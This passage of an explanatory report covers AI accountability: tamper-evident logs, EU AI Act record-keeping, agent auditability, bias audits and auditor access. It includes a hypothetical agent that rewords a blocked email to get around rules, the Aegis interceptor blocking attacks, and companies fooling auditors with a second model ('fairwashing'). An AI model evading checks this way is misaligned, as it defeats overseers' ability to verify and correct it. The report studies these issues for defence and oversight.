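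A chain of hashes can reveal later changes to a log entry, but no cryptography can show that the entry was true when the system wrote it. If the bureau sent the wrong woman's debts, the log will preserve the error. Nor can cryptography show that the log is complete. If a loan officer refused the applicant over the phone and the software had no way to record that, the entries before and after the call will still link without a gap. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log protects it only from then on, since someone may have altered it earlier. To test whether an entry is true, an investigator has to compare it with records that the bank doesn't control, such as the bureau's own file and the letter in the applicant's possession.

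### The EU's record-keeping duties

The EU's AI Act sets some of the most detailed record-keeping duties, but most of these have yet to take effect. They apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used in hiring, policing and access to essential services such as credit.

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The Act mostly leaves open which events, and sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places (European Union, 2024). Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a bank could comply on paper with a log that omits something an applicant's complaint depends on. However,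 the bank would have to defend the log as providing traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Union sets the same minimum for deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

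Six months is a short time to keep logs that a rejected job applicant may need. If she is turned down in January and learns in September that others her age were too, the employer may already have deleted them. She could argue that six months was never appropriate for a hiring system, but winning would not bring the logs back. Colorado's rule, for comparison, is three years.

Documents about the system itself last much longer. The European Union's *Art. 18 AI Act Documentation keeping* requires developers to keep the technical documentation and the records of their quality management system available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. In 2035, an authority might therefore be able to read how a supplier designed its 2028 hiring model but be unable to find any of the model's decisions.

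These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

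The legislators' stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms this. Only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision, and several had not yet appointed authorities. It would have been hard to comply with duties that nobody had fully specified. Still, record-keeping is a poor candidate for delay, because an authority appointed in 2028 could have inspected a log from 2026, and no one can create that log afterwards. Until the new dates, any duty to log a credit or hiring decision has to come from other law.

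Many systems will be exempt for longer still. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the date of the first unit counts, so a supplier that sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027 can still sell that model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, provided that the design stays the same. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even those that need improvement.

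The Omnibus also made some smaller changes to disclosure. Developers who conclude that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk must still enter it in an EU database, but with two fewer items of information. They must also document their reasons, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. But the Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents, so it could stop them from deleting logs during an investigation.

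### Records of what agents do

Logging becomes harder when the system is an *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as searching databases, sending messages and making payments. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed details the company should have kept private. The company needs to know what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that companies cannot answer such questions confidently with most deployed agent systems.

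They set out five dimensions of auditability, each of which supplies one part of an auditor's verdict:

- *Action recoverability*: whether the log shows what the agent did, with enough detail to reconstruct it.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: whether the log also shows the context, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents.
- *Policy checkability*: whether someone can determine from the log that the agent obeyed or broke a given rule.
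- *Responsibility attribution*: whether the log traces each action back through the chain of tools and agents to the person who started it.
- *Evidence integrity*: whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed.

They define measures for each dimension. For the first, they separate the share of relevant actions that appear in the log from the share of necessary details recorded for those actions. Suppose a bank's agent takes 20 actions while handling an application, and reconstructing each one requires five details: the tool, the data sent, the data returned, the caller and the time. A log that lists all 20 actions but records only the tool's name scores 100% on coverage and 20% on detail. An auditor could learn from it that the agent consulted a credit bureau, but not whose file the bureau returned.

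A log needs to cover an action's whole lifecycle because the same action can have an innocent or a troubling history. The agent in the email example might have tried to send a different message, been blocked, reworded it, and then received a person's approval. If the log contains only the last step, the auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the rules.

On policy checkability, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that the log's format has no place for, no number of entries can show whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a bank may require an employee to approve every refusal. If the log has no field for approvals, even a million entries can't show that the bank followed the rule once. Nian and colleagues classify this outcome as "undecidable", separate from compliance and violation. Their framework covers only rules that a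 machine can check. Whether an email disclosed enough to identify a customer depends on the email's meaning, and they leave such questions for later research.

A system counts as auditable if it reaches a minimum score on every dimension. Nian and colleagues leave the minimums to whoever deploys the system and give no evidence for where to set them. A company could therefore declare its agents auditable by choosing low minimums, much as a bank under NIST's framework can choose how many wrong refusals to tolerate.

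Nian and colleagues also describe three classes of mechanism for meeting these conditions. *Detect* means inspecting the code and configuration before deployment, which can reveal that nobody has set up logging for a tool but not what an agent will do. *Enforce* means intercepting each action the agent attempts, checking it against the rules, and writing a protected record. *Recover* means reconstructing events afterwards from whatever evidence survives. They argue that a company needs all three, since nobody can recover a detail that was never recorded and left no other trace.

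Nian and colleagues support each class with a test. For detection, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such basic security flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs.

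This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the scan looked for security flaws and did not measure logging. The scan's 617 findings are also better read as places to check than as confirmed defects, since only 134 were in the tool's highest-confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another agent platform, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, though the two scans aren't directly comparable.

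The test of enforcement is more persuasive. A program called Aegis sits between the agent and its tools and allows each action, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). Over 1,000 interceptions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also wrote hash-chained and signed records, the top level on the integrity scale. The records identified which component carried out an action but included only part of the chain of delegation behind it, so they would often not show who had set the agent to work. We can't tell from these 48 attacks how Aegis would fare against new ones, but the short delays undermine the objection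 that good logging slows agents down too much.

The researchers also tested what an auditor can learn when the logs are gone and only the final text remains. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The recovered boundaries between agents' passages overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, correct attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is not strong enough evidence to blame anyone. The method also has to be in place before the text is written, and it recovers only authorship, so it cannot repair an altered record or show whether an agent followed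 a rule.

Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet audited one deployed system from start to finish, and they examined only open-source projects, so companies' private systems may have better or worse logs. They propose an *Auditability Card*, on which developers would state how their system handles each of the five dimensions and what happens when logs are missing. The question about missing logs seems especially useful. On a sample card for Aegis, they answered that it has no built-in means of recovery.

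### When one company owes the account and another has the evidence

A good log is of limited use to the bank if another company holds it. In the loan case, the bank has the application, the score and the letter. The software supplier has the old versions of the model and knows how they weighed each input. The credit bureau has the file and the rule that matched it to the wrong woman. The applicant complains to the bank, which sees a low score and a correctly applied cut-off. The supplier can show that its model calculated the score properly from the data it received. The bureau never learns what the bank decided, so it has no reason to check the match.

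Sharma and Molamohammadi find the same division in hiring. Employers are legally responsible for discrimination, but they often receive only high-level summaries of the tools they use and cannot inspect the algorithms. Suppliers control the algorithms but know little about how they perform at each employer. Job sites such as LinkedIn may hold applicant data that an audit needs, but they are not obliged to share it. New York City's hiring law puts all the duties on employers, and suppliers can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

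The division also makes some faults hard to locate. A program that extracts information from CVs may show no bias when tested alone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Each company can then believe that it has complied. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the companies cooperated fully, none would see enough to audit the whole system.

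That seems too strong for a single decision. If the bank, the supplier and the bureau all logged the same application number, an investigator with access to all three logs could trace the wrong file from the bureau to the refusal letter in an afternoon. The argument is more convincing for patterns across thousands of decisions, because each company keeps updating its own component, and an auditor may end up testing a different combination from the one that produced the complaints. Sharma and Molamohammadi base their conclusion on published research and legal texts and did not try to audit such a system. Nian and colleagues list joining several companies' partial records as an unsolved problem.

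The AI Act requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's developer what information and technical access it will provide. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must generally give that company documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a use. The Omnibus made breaches of either duty subject to fines.

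These provisions help whoever counts as the developer, which usually excludes a bank that only uses a finished scoring system. The bank must keep only the logs it controls, and it may control very few if the model runs on the supplier's own servers. The supplier must then keep the logs, but the applicant has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. The bank can best protect itself by agreeing a contract before it buys that requires the supplier to keep old model versions and hand over the log for any disputed decision. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small employer buying a standard hiring package has much less bargaining power.

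### What logging costs in privacy and confidentiality

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a bank's decision to refuse credit contains the applicant's income and debts. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and keeps its logs for six months, it holds financial details of about 5,000 refused applicants at any time. If it kept the logs for ten years, it would hold details of 100,000. If someone steals the logs, all of these people are exposed, including the majority who will never complain.

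European data protection law requires organisations to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive logs can conflict with this requirement. They suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and restricting who can read what, but they have not established which of these would leave a log good enough for an audit. Redaction is risky because nobody knows in advance which detail a complaint will depend on. In the loan case, it was the identity of the person whose debts the bureau sent, which a privacy officer might redact first.

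Deleting a customer's entry breaks the chain of hashes that makes tampering evident. To avoid this, the bank can store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the data when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. The bank should mix a random number into the data before hashing, because otherwise someone could work out a salary or date of birth by hashing every possible value and looking for a match.

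The problem is most acute in testing for discrimination, because a bank can't easily compare refusal rates by ethnicity without data on ethnicity. The Omnibus now allows deployers as well as developers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. Deletion protects the people in the dataset, but a regulator who investigates later may find the bank's report of its test without the data needed to repeat it.

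Companies also want to keep secrets, sometimes for good reasons. Disclosure could show rejected fraudsters which details gave them away, and a competitor could learn a lot from a supplier's logs. These are reasons to give the full log to a court or regulator and a narrower extract to the applicant. They are weaker reasons for not keeping a log at all, because a court can still order a company to disclose a secret log. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, might eventually reduce the conflict between secrecy and disclosure.

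## How is a deployed AI system audited, and what access does the auditor need?

Logs and registers are useful only if somebody examines them, which is the auditor's job. An auditor might ask whether the bank refuses women more often than similar men, whether its staff tested the scoring model as bank policy requires, or whether the supplier's software performs as advertised. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that audits inform courts, regulators and citizens' groups but don't guarantee accountability, because those bodies must still understand and use the findings.

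### Kinds of audit

Auditors can examine an organisation, a model or an application. At the bank, an auditor of the organisation would look at who approved the scoring model and who monitors it. An auditor of the model would test the supplier's software on its own. An auditor of the application would look at the software as the bank uses it, with the bank's data, cut-off and staff. The three audits can reach different verdicts. For example, the model might predict default equally well for every group while the bank keeps refusing people because of someone else's debts, and probably only the auditor of the application would notice.

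Auditors also differ in whom they work for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who are the organisation's own employees, from outsiders it hires and from independent outsiders such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. An internal audit is worth more if the unit doing it has some power and some distance from the product. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

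Auditors can examine an AI system before or after deployment. After deployment, they may respond to an incident, return at fixed intervals or monitor the system continuously. Journalists and researchers mostly audit deployed systems, because outsiders need an invitation or a legal right to examine an unreleased one. Auditors can also test how a deployed system would behave under possible future conditions, for example by giving the bank's model the kind of applications it would receive in a recession.

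### The stages of an audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out one of the best-known audit procedures. Most of them worked at Google. They wrote the procedure for internal teams checking a product before launch, but most of the steps also suit a system already in use. They illustrate it with two invented clients of a consultancy. One wants photo booths triggered by a smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

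The audit starts with *scoping*, in which the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles it should meet and whom it could harm. They also write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A faulty photo booth annoys or excludes customers, while a faulty child abuse screening tool can lead to a child's death or break up a family.

In the *mapping* stage, the auditors find out who built each part, interview those people and review the records of earlier versions. They also begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering for listing and ranking foreseeable failures. For the photo booth, the list includes failures that affect autistic customers and people from cultures where smiling for a camera is less common.

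*Artifact collection* means gathering the documents that the product team should already have, including datasheets and model cards, and checking them against a list. If some are missing, the auditors may make the team write them. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that about 78% of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to test the software on older faces.

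In the next stage, *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is. In the final stage, *reflection*, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off by default. The abuse tool might be too risky to build. The auditors file everything in a design history, so that someone investigating a complaint years later can reconstruct the main decisions.

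Both clients are invented, so the examples show how the stages fit together but not whether they catch problems in practice. The procedure also sets no passing threshold. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be but leave the answer to future standards, and until those exist, the company judges itself against its own principles.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) changes both of these features. In its proposed *criterion audit*, an outside auditor checks the system against published criteria, reaches a clear verdict on each, and discloses at least part of the result. The company would usually run its own tests and the auditor would examine the evidence, so the external audit can use documents from an internal one.

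Lam and colleagues argue that having auditors review a company's own tests is efficient, and that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. That protection seems more important where the company has much to lose from a bad result. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have practical experience of the method and a commercial interest in it.

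### Ways of gathering evidence

An auditor can learn what a company intended by reading its code and documents. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts on Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. They suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify or drop it. But an auditor can't determine how a finished model behaves from its code and training data, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

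Auditors can instead analyse past decisions. These involve real people and the system as the organisation used it, but a difference between two groups' refusal rates may reflect a difference in their finances.

Outsiders without a company's cooperation can create automated test accounts, known as *sock puppets*, which imitate users. If two accounts differ only in their stated age and the platform shows them different job adverts, age is the likely reason. Outsiders can also ask real users to donate records of what the platform showed them. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than simulated behaviour, although volunteers may not be typical users. Sock puppets are of little use for auditing a bank, because it checks its customers' identities, but refused applicants could donate their rejection letters.

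### A paired test

An auditor can separate discrimination from real differences between applicants by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the characteristic being tested. Social scientists have tested human employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years.

Suppose an auditor sends the bank's model 1,000 pairs of loan applications. The first applicant in each pair has a man's name and the second has a woman's. The model treats both alike in 905 pairs, which reveal nothing about whom it favours. It accepts only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 35. If the name made no difference, these 95 pairs should divide roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

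(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625 / 95 ≈ 6.6

This corresponds to a *p-value* of about 0.01, which means that if the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one audit in a hundred. The auditor has good evidence that the name matters, though the effect is modest, at 25 extra acceptances per 1,000 pairs.

If the auditor sends only 100 pairs, and six favour the man and four the woman, the statistic is (6 − 4)² / 10 = 0.4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The gap of two percentage points is nearly as large as before, but ten split pairs are too few to distinguish it from chance. If the auditor had sent 1,000 pairs, and 60 had favoured the man and 40 the woman, the statistic would have been 4.0 and the p-value just under the customary limit of 0.05.

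A bank might present the smaller test as proof that it complies, so Cen and Alur want auditors to state who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, the bank gains by handing over as little data as possible, whereas a presumption of noncompliance gives it a reason to supply enough data to clear itself. Statistics can't determine which presumption is right, and a law that requires only "statistically significant" results doesn't specify one.

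In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran a paired test on real job applications. They obtained applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. Eight language models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5.

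The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. For one model, GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, told it to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. But other researchers have found disparities in the opposite direction with different tasks, and developers have since replaced all eight models. An employer can use the same method to test its own system but can't predict the result from this experiment.

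A paired test also misses discrimination through details that the test doesn't change. A model that isn't given names will pass a test that changes only names, but it might still mark down applicants for a dialect or a career break. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and gender, software could still predict both quite accurately from what remained, and the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed.

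The test also would not have helped the refused loan applicant. The auditor invents the applicants and supplies their data, so the test would not catch a credit bureau sending the wrong woman's file. Even a convincing result is about the model's general behaviour, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that such tests may not show whether the model made a mistake in a particular case.

### An audit of a public employment agency

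*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit that followed candidates through a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers using TalentClue, a commercial search platform. The audit analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. TalentClue searches its database and returns matching profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, and the employer chooses from it.

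Overall, the agency seemed to treat men and women equally. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then compared shortlisting rates for different kinds of job, dividing the women's rate by the men's. New York City's law on hiring tools relies on a similar ratio, and under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

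| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for other jobs. The vacancies matched to women paid €1,147 a year less on average, and a gap persisted in 15 of 20 sectors. For women aged 46 to 55, the shortlisting ratio was 0.77.

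Some groups are rare in the data or missing from it. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at 3.51%, against 11.89% for men, but there were only 285 such entries, so the rate is based on about ten shortlistings. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but are absent from the dataset. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether the agency had failed to register them, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them when preparing the data.

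The results also depend on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points, so something else probably helped to narrow it. An auditor who examined only 2017 would have reported a much more serious problem than one who examined only 2022. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. The evidence supports this, although Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, audits AI systems and could benefit from the extra work.

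The audit provides much weaker evidence about what caused the gap. Gender was missing from 24% of records. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the gap may reflect differences between candidates. The statistical tests treat entries as independent, although one job seeker may account for many of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The agency kept no record of the analysts' keywords, their reasons for rejecting people, or the profiles that TalentClue left out, so nobody can now recover this information. The platform allows analysts to filter by sex and age, but the agency doesn't know how often they did. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue ranked candidates. Galdón-Clavell established that women fared worse at the shortlisting stage for many jobs but, without this information, could not determine whether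 the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates was responsible.

### How much the auditor should see

Researchers disagree about how much of a system an auditor needs to see. With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. *White-box access* adds the model's internal workings, including its *weights* (the numbers it learns in training), and lets the auditor *fine-tune* the model, or train it further. *Grey-box access* covers anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind an output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds *outside-the-box access*, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

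"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. A model can receive so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and can easily miss rare failures. With black-box access, the auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it or trace a fault to its source. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can reveal dangerous abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

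Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. A black-box auditor can try many conversations and find no flattery, but the next one might contain some. A white-box auditor could examine whether the model's internal activity differs at all between conservative and liberal users. If it doesn't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to their politics. This would be stronger evidence, but they admit that methods for reading internal activity are imperfect.

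Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. This lets them test the model that people will encounter, whereas an auditor who sees only the training data or the code has to guess how the resulting model behaves. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The same test works on different models, costs little to repeat and exposes few secrets. Whether an auditor needs more access depends on the question the audit is meant to answer, which Cen and Alur say auditors should define precisely before requesting access.

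The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more than black-box access. It also seems better to match the auditor's access to the question the audit has to answer. For the refused loan applicant, a copy of the credit file would be more useful than full access to the model's weights.

| Question | Most useful access |
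|---|---|
| Does the model treat otherwise identical applicants differently? | Black-box |
| Did the bank refuse one group more often last year? | Records of past decisions |
| Why did the bank refuse this applicant? | The log, the credit file and the model version in use that day |
| Could further training undo a language model's safeguards? | White-box, or permission to fine-tune |
| Did the developer know about a fault before release? | Internal documents and test results |

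Companies object that wider access would expose trade secrets, help attackers and compromise personal data. Several laws reflect these concerns. Under California's privacy law, businesses don't have to divulge trade secrets in the required risk assessments, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires confidentiality in audits.

Casper and colleagues reply that developers can protect their secrets by controlling auditors' access instead of refusing it. A developer can let auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, though nobody has yet found a way to make this both flexible and secure. It can also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and legal penalties can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees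 may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

### Behaving well only when tested

Cen and Alur argue for black-box tests partly on the grounds that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the same system that customers use. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. An AI company could likewise make its system behave differently during an audit.

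Suppose a bank's model accepts 60% of men and 42% of women, a ratio of 0.70. A regulator orders the bank to set up an interface for auditors, and the bank connects it to a second model, which accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. The auditor measures a ratio of 0.83 and passes the bank. Sending ten times as many test applications would only make the measurement of the second model more precise.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies on such an interface alone cannot detect the substitution if the company knows what the auditor is measuring and can produce answers that pass. They call this practice *fairwashing*. Researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what its users saw during the 2024 European elections, and others found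 inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data. These cases show that interfaces can mislead auditors, though the cause may have been a technical fault rather than the companies' intent.

The remedy is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as test accounts it can't recognise or letters donated by real applicants. The two sources needn't match perfectly. In an experiment on census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy and cross-checked 127 answers out of 750 queries. If the company were honest, wrong guesses would produce about seven mismatches. If it had falsified a tenth of the answers, the auditor should expect about 19.

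The method detected manipulation 70% of the time in this experiment, which would deter some companies. It also fails if the company supplies the estimate of how often the guesses are wrong, because the company can then pass off falsifications as ordinary errors. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation an open problem.

White-box access doesn't remove the danger either, because the bank could hand over the weights of its presentable model and keep using the other one. The auditor needs some way to confirm that the model it inspects is the one making the decisions.

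### What a zero-knowledge proof can certify

Cryptography offers one way to do this without revealing the model. The bank first publishes a *commitment*, which works rather like the hashes that protect a log. It ties the bank to one model but discloses nothing about it. The bank then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which is mathematical evidence that a statement about the hidden model is true, for example that it accepts men and women at similar rates on a given set of applications. Later, the bank can attach a proof to each refusal letter, showing that the committed model produced the score.

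*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system of this kind, in which a company commits to a model and a dataset and proves that the model meets a standard of fairness between groups. Such proofs take a lot of computing, but the amount is falling. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights, which is large enough for many credit models but far smaller than the leading language models. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand, where an auditor asks about particular results. For a system that answers a constant stream of requests, checking a random sample takes much less computing but gives a weaker guarantee.

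A proof certifies only the statement in it. It could show that the bank's model correctly calculated a score of 584 from debts of €9,400, but not that the debts belonged to the applicant, that 620 was a reasonable cut-off, or that equal acceptance rates are the right measure of fairness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a model that passes on test data its maker already knows may do far worse on new data, so auditors need data that the maker has not seen.

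The company also has to cooperate, because only it can generate proofs about its hidden model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée and colleagues) says that platforms have yet to adopt such methods and that current regulation doesn't support them. For now, comparing a company's answers with an outside source is more practical.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Independence affects both what auditors look for and whether people believe them. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can become a form of "reputation management". But internal auditors can see training data and talk to engineers, which outsiders often can't. A hired auditor may get similar access, but the company chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and can hire someone more agreeable next time. Journalists and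 campaign groups have no client to please, but they usually have to rely on test accounts and donated data.

Lam and colleagues draw on financial auditing, where companies also pay their auditors but the public broadly trusts the results because of safeguards. In the United States, financial auditors must follow common standards and report conflicts of interest, and a separate oversight board audits them. Lam and colleagues would allow an AI company to pay its auditor under similarly rigorous safeguards. These could include legal liability for false assurances, a ban on selling other services to the same client, or having the government select the auditor. The Digital Services Act already bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

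The comparison with financial auditing is convincing on confidentiality, since financial auditors routinely see secrets without leaking them. Financial auditing also offers a useful precedent on access. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept doing manual checks and worked "around the computer". After the Equity Funding scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting software, and auditors had to examine the software itself. Auditors who only send test inputs to an AI model are arguably in the same position as those earlier auditors, because they don't examine the model itself.

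The comparison with financial auditing is less convincing on standards. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules that their profession has developed over decades. AI auditors have no agreed rules on which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap to tolerate, and Lam and colleagues describe training and certification as only beginning. Two competent auditors could examine the same bank and reach opposite verdicts, so the bank can choose the method it prefers. Financial auditors can also check a company's claims with outsiders, for example by asking the company's bank to confirm a balance. An AI auditor who depends on the company's own test interface has no such outside check. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore treat the rule that companies must never supply the auditor's reference data as a form of auditor independence.

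When someone other than the audited organization pays for an audit, the auditor is more independent, but the funder can still limit what the audit covers. The Barcelona audit was part of an EU research project, so Galdón-Clavell did not depend on the agency's approval for the next contract. But the funding terms restricted the audit to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell could not assess privacy or governance in depth, despite identifying both as possible risks at the agency.

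## Have legally required audits worked?

Most of the audits described so far took place because a company, a researcher or a funder wanted one. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it has the longest record of compulsory audits. The results have been poor. Few employers have published an audit, the published audits often contain little useful information, and the city has barely enforced the law. But outsiders who studied the law have learned a good deal about how to write a better one.

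### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

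The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking CVs. The first gives the ranking more weight than the interview, while the second weighs the two equally. Only the first needs an audit, and nobody outside either company knows how much weight it gives the ranking.

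### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the calculation is:

- men's selection rate: 50 / 100 = 0.50
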